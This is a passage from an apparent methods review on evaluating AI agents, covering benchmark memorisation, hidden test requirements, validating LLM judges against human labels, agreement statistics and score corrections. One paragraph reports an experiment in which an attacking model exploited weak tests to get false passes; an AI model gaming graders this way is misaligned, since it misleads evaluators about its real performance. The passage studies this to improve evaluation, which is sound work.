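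The 65% probably overstates how many tasks the models had memorised, because it includes correctly naming the affected file, and a model that knows Django well can often guess which file a bug is in. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench Verified tasks with similar bug fixes from the same projects that weren't in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −3 to 23, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison fixes were also public, so the model may have seen those too.

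Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. This lowered pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points but did not lower them on tasks created after the models' release, so familiarity with the old projects clearly helped. The experiment doesn't separate remembering a particular fix from knowing a famous project well, an advantage an experienced programmer would also have.

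### How memory turns an unfair test into a biased ranking

A remembered detail matters most when the agent couldn't have learned it any other way. The tests for the SWE-bench Verified task django-14725 require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, which was still in development at the point where the task begins. An equally able model that had not been trained on that release could build the same feature, choose another name and fail.

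If no model remembered anything, hidden requirements would lower all scores but usually leave the ranking alone. Let $a$ be the chance that a model does the requested work correctly, $h$ the share of tasks with a hidden requirement, and $m$ the share of those requirements that the model remembers. If nobody guesses a requirement,

$$\text{score} = a(1-h) + a\,h\,m = a\,[1 - h(1-m)].$$

If $m = 0$ for every model, each score is $a(1-h)$ and the better model still comes first. OpenAI's audit implies that $h$ is at least about 0.15 in SWE-bench Verified, since 75 of the 500 tasks had tests that enforced unstated details or functions. Suppose one model does 90% of the work correctly and remembers none of these requirements, while another does 85% correctly and remembers half. With $h = 0.15$, the better model scores 76.5% and the other 78.6%, so the worse model ranks first even though both took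 the same tests under the same conditions.

Removing hidden requirements would remove this bias, though a remembered fix can also help on a fair task. Checking for copied solutions is less effective. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, compared passing patches with the reference patch and found no cluster of near-identical ones. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself.

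OpenAI recommends putting published datasets behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique text that lets developers filter the files out of training data. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation. OpenAI also recommends privately written benchmarks, which are safer from memorisation but harder for anyone else to check.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

SWE-Bench Pro shows the value of outside checks. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's public tasks, done with help from Claude. In one task, the tests checked whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and required the answer "false". The original programmer had got the operator wrong, and the tests preserved the mistake. OpenAI's own audit came more than four months later. If the benchmark had been private,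 an outsider couldn't have found that test, and users would have had to trust the builder to find it.

Published transcripts help in a similar way. CAISI notes that after users discovered that SWE-bench's version history could leak solutions, they could check the leaderboard's public logs to see how much this had affected the results.

Publishing a grader also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. In Houlamy and colleagues' experiment, the attacking model passed because of weak tests in 10% of completed attempts without the grading code and 20% with it. Part of this gap may come from the model's safeguards, which stopped more of the attempts made without the code. But outsiders can report a weak test only if they can see it, and the test keeps producing false passes until the builder fixes it.

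Secrecy is also incomplete, because a model's developer can see the prompts that an evaluator sends to its servers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the model and the private test inside encrypted hardware, so that neither side sees the other's material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. A benchmark's builder can't guarantee that nobody will run it with settings that leak information to the agent, so whoever publishes a score should also publish the settings.

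Several projects combine secrecy with publication. Ye and colleagues publish Claw-Eval but keep a private extension built in the same way. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its scored items private and publishes its methods, its results and examples that were never in the scored set. *Know2Guess* (2026) suggests a public set alongside a hidden one that the builder refreshes regularly and releases after a delay. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam, with everything made public afterwards.

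Delayed release seems the best of these for agent benchmarks, because outsiders eventually see the tests that produced the scores. Example items show what a benchmark looks like, but the builder may have chosen unusually good ones. If full release isn't possible, the builder could publish and retire a random sample of the scored tasks. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 50 would let outsiders estimate that rate to within about 13 percentage points, though they couldn't repair the tasks that remained hidden.

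Some tasks need very little secrecy. The builder of the flight task could publish the instruction, the grading code and a program that generates a new set of flights from a random seed. Anyone could run the program with their own seed and check the grader's total. Only the seed for the scored run would have to stay secret, and only until the run ended. Because the flights would be new, a model that remembered the answer 135 from an earlier version would gain nothing. Tasks like those in SWE-bench can't be regenerated this way, because each comes from a bug in a real project with only one history.

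## Collecting human verdicts to test the grader against

A grader can give wrong verdicts even when its answers are hidden from the agent. To measure how often this happens, its builder needs a sample of runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The most important choice is whether to show those people only the evidence the grader had, or more.

### Giving people the judge's evidence

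*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave its human labellers exactly the information its judge had. The benchmark tests agents that act on images, for instance by scheduling an event from a photo of a poster, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether each run succeeded. Three experts in tool-using agents labelled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The information they were given included the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database. This was meant to prevent "information asymmetry" from causing differences between the experts' verdicts and the judge's.

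The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 86 of the 100 runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.71. The judge passed only 2 of the 56 runs the experts failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 they passed. Ma and colleagues conclude that their published success rates are a lower bound on the agents' true performance.

The study's design does not fully support that conclusion. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafted the tasks, including the values that a correct run should contain. Suppose it misread 8 p.m. on a poster as 3 p.m., and an agent made the same mistake. The judge and the experts could all have checked the poster, but their instructions would have listed 3 p.m. as correct. If they all passed the run, the comparison would count that as agreement. People had reviewed every task, so such errors should be rare, but this comparison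 is poorly suited to finding them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may systematically miss some kinds of failure.

Some failures don't show up in the evidence that the judge and the human share. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent achieved each of several subgoals, such as turning on Wi-Fi. The paper acknowledges that this judge can't detect a silent failure, where the database doesn't change as it should but the trajectory shows no sign of it. A person reading the same trajectory would miss it too, so both would mark the subgoal as achieved and kappa would go up.

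### Giving people more evidence

Dücker and colleagues had bankers judge the finished spreadsheets and slides in their original formats, but one of the graders being tested never opened a file. Im gave annotators the company's policy, the full transcript, the calls that changed data and a record of whether a change took effect. That study's main judge had a shortened transcript and no policy.

The two designs measure different things. For a given run, let $J$ be the judge's verdict, $H_1$ a person's verdict on the judge's evidence, and $H_2$ the person's verdict after seeing the fuller evidence. If $J$ differs from $H_2$, then either $J$ differs from $H_1$ or $H_1$ differs from $H_2$, so

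$$P(J \neq H_2) \;\leq\; P(J \neq H_1) + P(H_1 \neq H_2).$$

A matched study measures $P(J \neq H_1)$, which shows whether the judge reads its evidence as a person would. It doesn't measure $P(H_1 \neq H_2)$, which is how often the missing evidence would change the person's verdict. If the first is 10% and the second is 15%, the matched study reports 90% agreement, but the judge could disagree with the better-informed verdict anywhere from 5% to 25% of the time.

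To estimate how often a judge is wrong, a builder therefore needs to show human reviewers the fuller evidence. Matched evidence, where reviewers see only what the judge saw, helps explain why it is wrong. If reviewers reach a different verdict from the same material, the judge needs a better model or prompt. If they make the same mistakes as the judge until they open the database, the judge needs more access. Im's test with the policy and the full transcript is close to a matched comparison, and it suggests the model is at fault, since GPT-4.1 mini still passed every forbidden write.

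The same annotators can supply both measurements. In the flight task, they would first read the trajectory and record a verdict, then compare the database before and after the run and record another. An agent that saved 135 but accidentally altered a flight record might pass the first time and fail the second. Because people may be reluctant to change their first verdict, a few annotators should see both the trajectory and the database comparison from the start.

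The builder should also check what the annotators receive. Im found that the program preparing the annotators' material was cutting off text, as the study's safety checks had also done, and fixed it before labelling began. If the judge and the annotators are missing the same text, both can overlook the same problems, even in a study meant to use fuller evidence.

### What to hide from the annotators

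Im's annotators didn't see the expected outcome, the agent's model, the safety configuration or any grader's verdict. Hiding the expected outcome let the study test reference-based scoring as well as the judges. Annotators who have seen an answer key may find a wrong answer plausible, as hindsight bias would predict. But without the key, they have to work out the right outcome themselves and can make mistakes. A sensible compromise is to collect their verdicts first, then show them the key and ask them to re-examine any conflicts, keeping both sets of labels.

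Brown and colleagues found that judges often defer to a verdict in their prompt. People may do the same. To validate their judge, Chong and colleagues asked people to label each of its subgoal predictions as a success, a failure or ambiguous, but they don't mention hiding the predictions from the annotators. They took more care when validating a tool that names the agent's errors. Annotators first listed the errors they found from the trajectory and the subgoals, then compared their list with the tool's. The annotators and the tool disagreed on 6% to 23% of subgoals, depending on the agent and dataset.

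### Choosing which runs to label

A random sample is simple but can waste labels on easy runs. In Im's study, reference-based scoring passed and the judge failed only 17 of 2,160 runs, so a random sample of 120 would contain about one. Im instead divided the runs by type of task, safety configuration and pattern of disagreement between graders, and sampled from each group. The results then have to be reweighted:

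$$\hat{a} = \sum_h W_h\, a_h,$$

where $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of all runs and $a_h$ is the judge's agreement with people in the sample from that group.

Suppose two graders agree on 1,600 runs and disagree on 400, and people label 60 runs from each group. One grader matches the human label on 57 of the 60 runs where the graders agree and 24 of the 60 where they disagree. Its unweighted agreement with the human labels is 81 out of 120, or 67.5%. The correct estimate for all 2,000 runs weights each group by its share of the runs, which gives $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 84\%$.

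People should still label some runs on which every grader agrees. Reference-based scoring, the judge and the one-bit check all passed the same 52.6% of Im's runs, and any failure that all three missed must be among those runs.

The sample should include several agents, because a judge may be better at grading some than others. The kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 that Chong and colleagues highlight is for a GPT-5 agent on two datasets. For a GPT-4.1 agent, it was 0.71 and 0.60. The judge was also GPT-4.1 and might have been lenient towards its own model, but each figure is based on just 27 to 42 subgoals, so the difference could be partly chance.

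A builder who uses human labels to choose between judges should test the chosen judge on new runs. Ma and colleagues compared four judges on their 100 runs and cite the results as a reason for choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its 86% may be slightly inflated.

### Asking separate questions

A single pass-or-fail verdict can hide the reason for a disagreement. Im's separate labels for the task, the policy and the data change avoid this. Under the labelling guide, an agent that confirms the right request but applies it to the wrong item has followed the policy but got the task and the data change wrong.

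The judge in Ma and colleagues' study marks five criteria, including whether the agent took accurate information from the images, but each expert gave only one verdict on the agent. We therefore can't use these verdicts to check whether the judge failed a run for the right reason. This weakens the support for one of the paper's main findings, that misread images cause 53% of the best agent's failures, because it depends on the individual criteria.

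One annotator also labelled whether the simulated user behaved plausibly, and failed it in 10 of the 100 runs. A separate judge failed it in 21, but only 4 of these were among the annotator's 10, for a kappa of 0.14. Ma and colleagues used this judge to remove runs with a faulty user, and found that the ranking of agents stayed the same. This is weak evidence that faulty users don't affect the ranking, because the simulated user was probably fine in most of the removed runs.

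### How labelling rules change the result

Chong and colleagues counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. To see how much this can matter, suppose a person labels 24 subgoals as successes, 10 as failures and 6 as ambiguous. The judge disagrees on two of the successes and two of the failures, and marks three of the six ambiguous cases as successes.

| Treatment of the 6 ambiguous cases | Agreement | Kappa |
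|---|---|---|
| Count them as agreement | 90% | 0.77 |
| Leave them out | 88% | 0.72 |
| Count them as disagreement | 75% | 0.43 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every row. Chong and colleagues don't report how many cases were ambiguous, so readers can't tell how much the rule raised the reported figures. It would be fairer to exclude ambiguous cases and report how many there were, although this would also remove some of the hardest cases.

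A very detailed rubric can produce high agreement too. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality of an agent's process as well as its result. A judge rates each turn on whether it serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and verifies results. To test the judge, three experts rated 50 turns from 25 tasks, using the judge's rubrics and the trajectory up to each turn. They first practised together on five other turns. Kappa was 0.87 among the experts and 0.85 between the judge and their average rating.

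These figures show that people and the judge apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not that the rubrics describe good work. In a task about reconciling sales records, for example, an agent can earn top marks for efficiency by reading all three files in one call. Two people can agree that it did so without considering whether it matters. The scores' moderate correlation with task success (0.47) is better evidence that they are meaningful.

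The kappa between judge and experts also depends on a rounding rule that Wu and colleagues don't give. The experts scored in steps of 0.2 from 0 to 1, while the judge's published scores include values such as 0.5 and 0.7. The paper also gives the same 0.87 as the agreement among the experts who wrote the first rubrics, but the procedure it describes is for the people who applied those rubrics.

### Who labels, and how they settle disagreements

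Some criteria need a specialist to judge them. The banking tasks take a banker five hours on average, and their rubrics rely on accounting conventions that an outsider might not know. Wu and colleagues' experts worked in software engineering, data analysis and compliance, but the turns they rated came from eight fields, including education and travel. This mismatch matters less when a rubric spells out what to look for, but the experts may have been less able to notice a mistake in the rubric itself.

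Annotators should finish their labels independently before discussing them. Otherwise, their agreement partly reflects who was more persuasive. Im and a colleague disagreed on at least one question in 62 of 120 runs, and settled 80 of the 360 labels at a meeting where they wrote down a reason for each decision. They kept the original labels, so Im could repeat the analysis using only the labels they had agreed on from the start. The main conclusions about task success and data changes held, but the ranking of graders on policy compliance changed. Repeating the analysis this way is a good test of whether adjudication drove the result, but the labels annotators agree on from the start tend to be the easier ones, so they are a poor replacement for the full set.

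Ma and colleagues used a majority vote instead, which is quicker and prevents one person from dominating a discussion. But it can overrule the only annotator who noticed a mistake. The senior reviewer in Dücker and colleagues' study could also correct labels the bankers had agreed on, and so fix errors that both had made.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

If careful people often disagree about a run, no judge can agree with all of them. The table compares independent human labels from four studies.

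| Study | What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Quality of each turn, with a detailed rubric | not given | 0.87 |
| Dücker and colleagues | Whether banking work met a criterion | 92.1% | 0.82 |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| Im | Whether the agent handled the task correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Im | Whether it was right to change the data or not | 75.0% | 0.48 |
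| Im | Whether it followed the policy, second round | 74.2% | 0.31 |

Agreement between individual people doesn't strictly limit how well a judge can agree with a label that combines several people's verdicts. Ma and colleagues describe their judge's kappa of 0.71 as close to the ceiling of 0.78 between experts, but they compared the judge with the majority of three experts, which is usually more reliable than any one of them. The experts' average pairwise agreement of 89.3% implies that they split on about 16 of the 100 runs. One expert was outvoted on each of these, so each expert differed from the majority on about 5 runs on average, while the judge differed on 14. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because each one's vote helps decide the majority, but it suggests that the judge had more room to improve than the two kappas imply.

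Human disagreement was the main obstacle on policy compliance. After a first round of labelling, Im and the other annotator adopted their final-state rule and labelled every run again. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both now called more runs compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Calling every run compliant would match the final labels on an estimated 68.8% of all runs, and none of the four main graders did better. With labels this uncertain, it's hard to tell whether the graders or the labels are at fault, so Im is right not to rank the graders on policy compliance.

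Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a check on a recorded event. For example, the database shows whether a customer cancelled within 24 hours of booking. Other clauses will still need interpretation. If experts still disagree about a clause after discussing it, the benchmark's builder should clarify it or leave it out of the score. Otherwise, the grader's interpretation would be a hidden requirement.

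## Measuring agreement and correcting scores for grader error

When people label a sample of graded runs, each run falls into one of four groups. Let $a$ be the share of runs that both the person and the grader pass, $b$ the share that only the grader passes (false passes), $c$ the share that only the person passes (false fails), and $d$ the share that both fail. The usual measures of a grader are all calculated from these four numbers.

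| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | $p_a = a + d$ | Share of runs with the same verdict |
| Sensitivity | $a/(a+c)$ | Share of good runs that the grader passes |
| Specificity | $d/(b+d)$ | Share of failed runs that the grader fails |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_a - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$ | Agreement beyond chance |
| Gwet's AC1 | $(p_a - p_g)/(1 - p_g)$ | The same, with a different estimate of chance |
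| F1 on the failing class | $2d/(2d+b+c)$ | Combines the share of failures caught with the share of "fail" verdicts that were right |

Kappa and AC1 differ only in the agreement they expect from chance:

$$p_e = (a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d), \qquad p_g = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the grader's pass rate and the person's.

### What the measures hide when most runs pass

Suppose people pass 90 of 100 runs. One grader passes everything. Another catches 8 of the 10 failures but also fails 8 good runs.

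| Measure | Passes everything | Catches 8 of 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 91% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 on the passing class | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 on the failing class | 0 | 0.62 |

Raw agreement doesn't distinguish between these graders. AC1 and the ordinary F1, which treats a pass as the positive class, are even slightly higher for the useless grader.

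AC1 exists because kappa can look too low when almost all labels are the same. In Im's study, for example, the annotators' agreement on policy compliance had a kappa of 0.31 but an AC1 of 0.60. AC1 is therefore reasonable for reporting agreement between careful people, but it's a poor choice for testing a grader because it barely penalises passing everything, which is the fault to look for.

Kappa doesn't show whether a grader's errors are false passes or false fails, and it changes with the success rate. A grader that passes 90% of good runs and fails 80% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.70 when half of the runs succeed and 0.53 when 90% do. Kappas from two benchmarks with different success rates are therefore hard to compare.

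Specificity doesn't depend on the success rate, but when few runs fail, its estimate is based on only those few runs. F1 on the failing class has the same weakness, and it also combines missed failures and false alarms into one number.

### A worked example from τ²-bench

Im reports false passes and false fails on task correctness as shares of all runs, so the four numbers follow by subtraction. People passed 56.8% of runs and failed 43.2%. The judge that read transcripts made 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails:

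$$a = 0.568 - 0.018 = 0.550, \quad b = 0.399, \quad c = 0.018, \quad d = 0.432 - 0.399 = 0.033.$$

It passed $0.550 + 0.399 = 94.9\%$ of runs and caught $0.033/0.432 = 7.6\%$ of the failures. Its kappa is

$$p_e = 0.949 \times 0.568 + 0.051 \times 0.432 = 0.561, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.583 - 0.561}{1 - 0.561} = 0.05.$$

Reference-based scoring made 7.0% false passes and 11.2% false fails. That gives $a = 0.456$ and $d = 0.362$, a pass rate of 52.6%, and

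$$p_e = 0.526 \times 0.568 + 0.474 \times 0.432 = 0.504, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.818 - 0.504}{1 - 0.504} = 0.63.$$

| Grader | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | AC1 | F1 on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | 58% | 97% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Reference-based scoring | 82% | 80% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Pass every run | 57% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

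The bottom row shows that the judge's 58% comes almost entirely from passing runs indiscriminately. Any table of grader agreement should include such a row, since it is trivial to calculate.

### How much a small sample can settle

The checklist judge for CUA-World agreed with people on 56 of 60 runs. To find the range of true agreement rates that fits such a result, a common choice is the Wilson interval,

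$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For $\hat{p} = 56/60$ and $n = 60$, it runs from 84% to 97%. The direct judge's 49 of 60 gives 70% to 89%.

Both judges graded the same runs, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't settle whether the checklist judge is better. That depends on the runs that only one judge graded correctly. If the direct judge also made all four of the checklist judge's errors, there were seven such runs and the checklist judge was right on all of them. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If the judges had no errors in common, the checklist judge was right on 11 such runs and the direct judge on 4, and the figure is about 12%. Aggarwal and colleagues could answer the question by publishing how many runs each judge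 alone graded correctly.

The intervals are much wider for specificity. A random sample of 60 runs from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time contains about 6 failures. If the grader catches 5 of them, its specificity could be from 44% to 97%. Sampling by group, as Im did, can supply more failures.

### When wrong verdicts cancel out

A grader can get many runs wrong and still report the right success rate if its false passes and false fails cancel out. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of runs and wrongly failed 13.2% when it graded without the policy document. It therefore passed 56.7% of runs, almost exactly the human rate, despite misgrading 26% of them.

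This works only for agents with a success rate near 57%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an agent that truly succeeds on 20% of runs would score about 40%, and one that succeeds on 90% would score about 72%. The judge would shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 33. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low success rates and understate high ones, and that its error rates determine the success rate at which it switches from one to the other.

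### Correcting the observed score

Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate, $p$ the share of runs that the grader passes, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The grader's passes are the good runs it recognised plus the bad runs it missed:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1 - q_0) + \theta\,(q_0 + q_1 - 1).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

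Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

In Im's study, $J$ is $0.803 + 0.838 - 1 = 0.641$ for reference-based scoring and $0.9683 + 0.0764 - 1 = 0.0447$ for the transcript judge. Correcting the pass rates from the labelled sample would be circular, because the error rates come from the same runs and the formula would simply return 56.8%. Across all 2,160 runs, however, reference-based scoring passed 53.4% and the judge passed 95.6%. The corrected rates are

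$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \frac{0.534 + 0.838 - 1}{0.641} = 0.58, \qquad \theta_{\text{judge}} = \frac{0.9560 + 0.0764 - 1}{0.0447} = 0.72.$$

The judge's figure is 16 points above the human estimate because the judge passed 95.6% of all runs but a weighted 94.9% of the labelled ones. Dividing by 0.0447 multiplies that 0.7-point difference by 22.

With these error rates, the judge would pass 92.4% of runs by an agent that failed every task and 96.8% of runs by a perfect agent. Every agent would score within this 4.4-point range, so even a large difference between two agents would produce only a small difference in their scores.

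### Putting an interval around the corrected score

A corrected score is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{J^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of graded runs and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Grading more runs shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels, and a small $J$ inflates all three.

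Im's annotators labelled 52 failures and 68 successes. These labels give a 95% interval of about 47% to 69% for reference-based scoring and 0% to 100% for the judge. Both calculations treat the labels as a simple random sample. But Im sampled by group, and the 2,160 runs are 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The 120 human labels alone put the success rate between about 48% and 66%. The corrected reference-based score gives a wider range because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled runs succeeded.

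### Adding the grader's verdicts to the human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that starts from the human success rate in the labelled sample. It then adjusts this rate according to how the grader's pass rate on all runs differs from its pass rate on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

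The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's scores follow human judgments. For reference-based scoring, $\lambda$ is about 0.63, so the estimate is $0.568 + 0.63 \times (0.534 - 0.526) = 0.573$.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the grader's verdicts are worth in human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)},$$

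where $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labelled runs, $N$ the number of all runs and $\rho$ the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. For reference-based scoring, $\rho^2$ is about 0.40, and its 2,160 verdicts make 120 labels as informative as 194. For the transcript judge, $\rho^2$ is about 0.01, and 120 labels become 121. All of the judge's work is worth one more human label.

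| Method | With reference-based scoring | With the transcript judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 53% | 96% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 58% (47–69%) | 72% (0–100%) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% (50–64%) | 57% (48–66%) |
| Human labels alone | 57% (48–66%) | 57% (48–66%) |

When the judge is poor, prediction-powered inference relies on the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unreliable. Simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed the same pattern. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered estimates more precise than Rogan–Gladen estimates for pass-or-fail verdicts.

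The newer method requires the builder to choose the labelled runs at random from the runs being scored, or to correct for any other sampling plan. Arawjo also warns builders not to adjust the judge's prompt after looking at those labels, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's errors.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By this standard, even reference-based scoring only just qualifies on τ²-bench. Thirty labels is the minimum for the method to work, and too few to separate similar agents. With 1,000 graded runs and a good judge ($\rho^2 = 0.6$), 30 labels give about as much precision as 72 labels would alone, which still leaves a margin of error of about ±12 points for an agent that succeeds half the time.

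### Why high agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction

Researchers often report a high kappa and then compare agents on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and counted how often a statistical test found a difference between equal conditions. This false positive rate should be 5%, but it was about 37% with pass-or-fail scores and a kappa of 0.81. With numerical ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was high.

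A precise judge with a small bias is misleading because it applies the bias consistently. Suppose a judge slightly favours long reports and one agent writes longer reports than another. If the judge's verdicts are otherwise accurate, the bias looks like a real difference between the agents, whereas noisy verdicts would hide the effect.

These simulations show that a biased judge can make a comparison between agents go wrong, but they don't show how often real judges are biased enough to do this. They also show that kappa can't rule out the problem, because kappa measures agreement over all runs together, and the comparison goes wrong when the judge's errors differ between agents.

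### Using one agent's error rates for another

Labelling new runs for every agent is expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the judge's error rates can be measured once and reused in the Rogan–Gladen correction, even if a new agent succeeds more or less often, as long as the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a run is correct.

Fiedler tested this assumption on multiple-choice exam questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Assuming the same error rates for both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead (interval 6 to 24), which is the right direction but too large, and the interval also missed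 the true value.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference in $J$ between the models, with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the same error rates shouldn't be used to correct both models' scores. Sharing error rates can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. This happened in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate but the shared correction favoured Qwen by 9 points.

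*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a correction. The study used a model to classify 65,704 pairs of items as similar or not, where the items in each pair came from different reviewers of scientific papers. It gives the counts behind the classifier's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and states the assumption that the error rates are the same across all pairs. It calculates intervals by resampling whole reviewed papers, since pairs from one paper aren't independent.

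### How much the choice of judge moves a score

AgentRewardBench, by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), was an early comparison of judges for agents. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents for success, side effects and needless repetition, and the researchers scored 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders against these labels. According to Im's summary, the rule-based graders reported fewer successes than the experts did.

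Later studies have measured how much the choice of judge changes an agent's score. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of phone tasks across 26 apps that share one fictional user's data. Four annotators divided 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 among themselves and passed 52 (40.6%). The benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with them on 89% of runs (kappa 0.77).

Jang and colleagues then had five other models grade the same runs. The six judges passed between 20.3% and 39.1% of the runs. GPT-5.4, the larger version of the benchmark's own judge, was the strictest. It passed only 1 of the 76 failed runs but rejected 27 of the 52 successful ones, so the larger model was a worse judge here. Claude Opus 4.6 was the second strictest, even though it had produced the runs.

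The judge's design also affected how often it wrongly marked rubric criteria as met. The version that read the whole trajectory did so for 79 of 1,094 criteria. The version that looked at each screenshot separately, and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to show it, did so for 188.

The published F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.87 hardly show this difference because they measure how well the grader identifies met criteria, and about two thirds of the criteria were met. F1 on the unmet criteria, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.79 for the whole-trajectory version and 0.62 for the screenshot version. The screenshot version identified fewer than half of the unmet criteria.

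*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, using 931 human-labelled Android runs by four agents on tasks from six benchmarks. It tested 30 judges, combining six grading methods with five models, and their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used a simple method introduced in the paper, which showed Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 screenshots from the run. Individual annotators agreed with each other on 88.4% of runs, so judges may not be able to score much above 90.9% without better labels.

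Accuracy didn't reveal which way a judge erred. On the AndroidWorld part of the data, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were both 88.8% accurate. GPT-5.2 recognised 75.6% of the successes, and 93.7% of its passes were right (its precision). For Qwen, the figures were 93.6% and 80.2%. The ratio of reported to true successes follows from these:

$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{true successes}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}}.$$

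GPT-5.2 undercounted successes by 19%, and Qwen overcounted them by 17%. A leaderboard that used one judge for some agents and the other for the rest would be badly misleading.

Wang and colleagues also checked which measures of a judge predict whether it ranks agents correctly. F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) predicted this well, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87, but the correlation for precision was 0.00. That makes sense, since a judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes.

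They report that the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 entries, where each entry is one agent on one benchmark. Only four agents attempted each benchmark, so an agent could move at most three places on a leaderboard for a single benchmark. Each entry has only about 39 runs, so a few changed verdicts can move it several places in the combined ranking.

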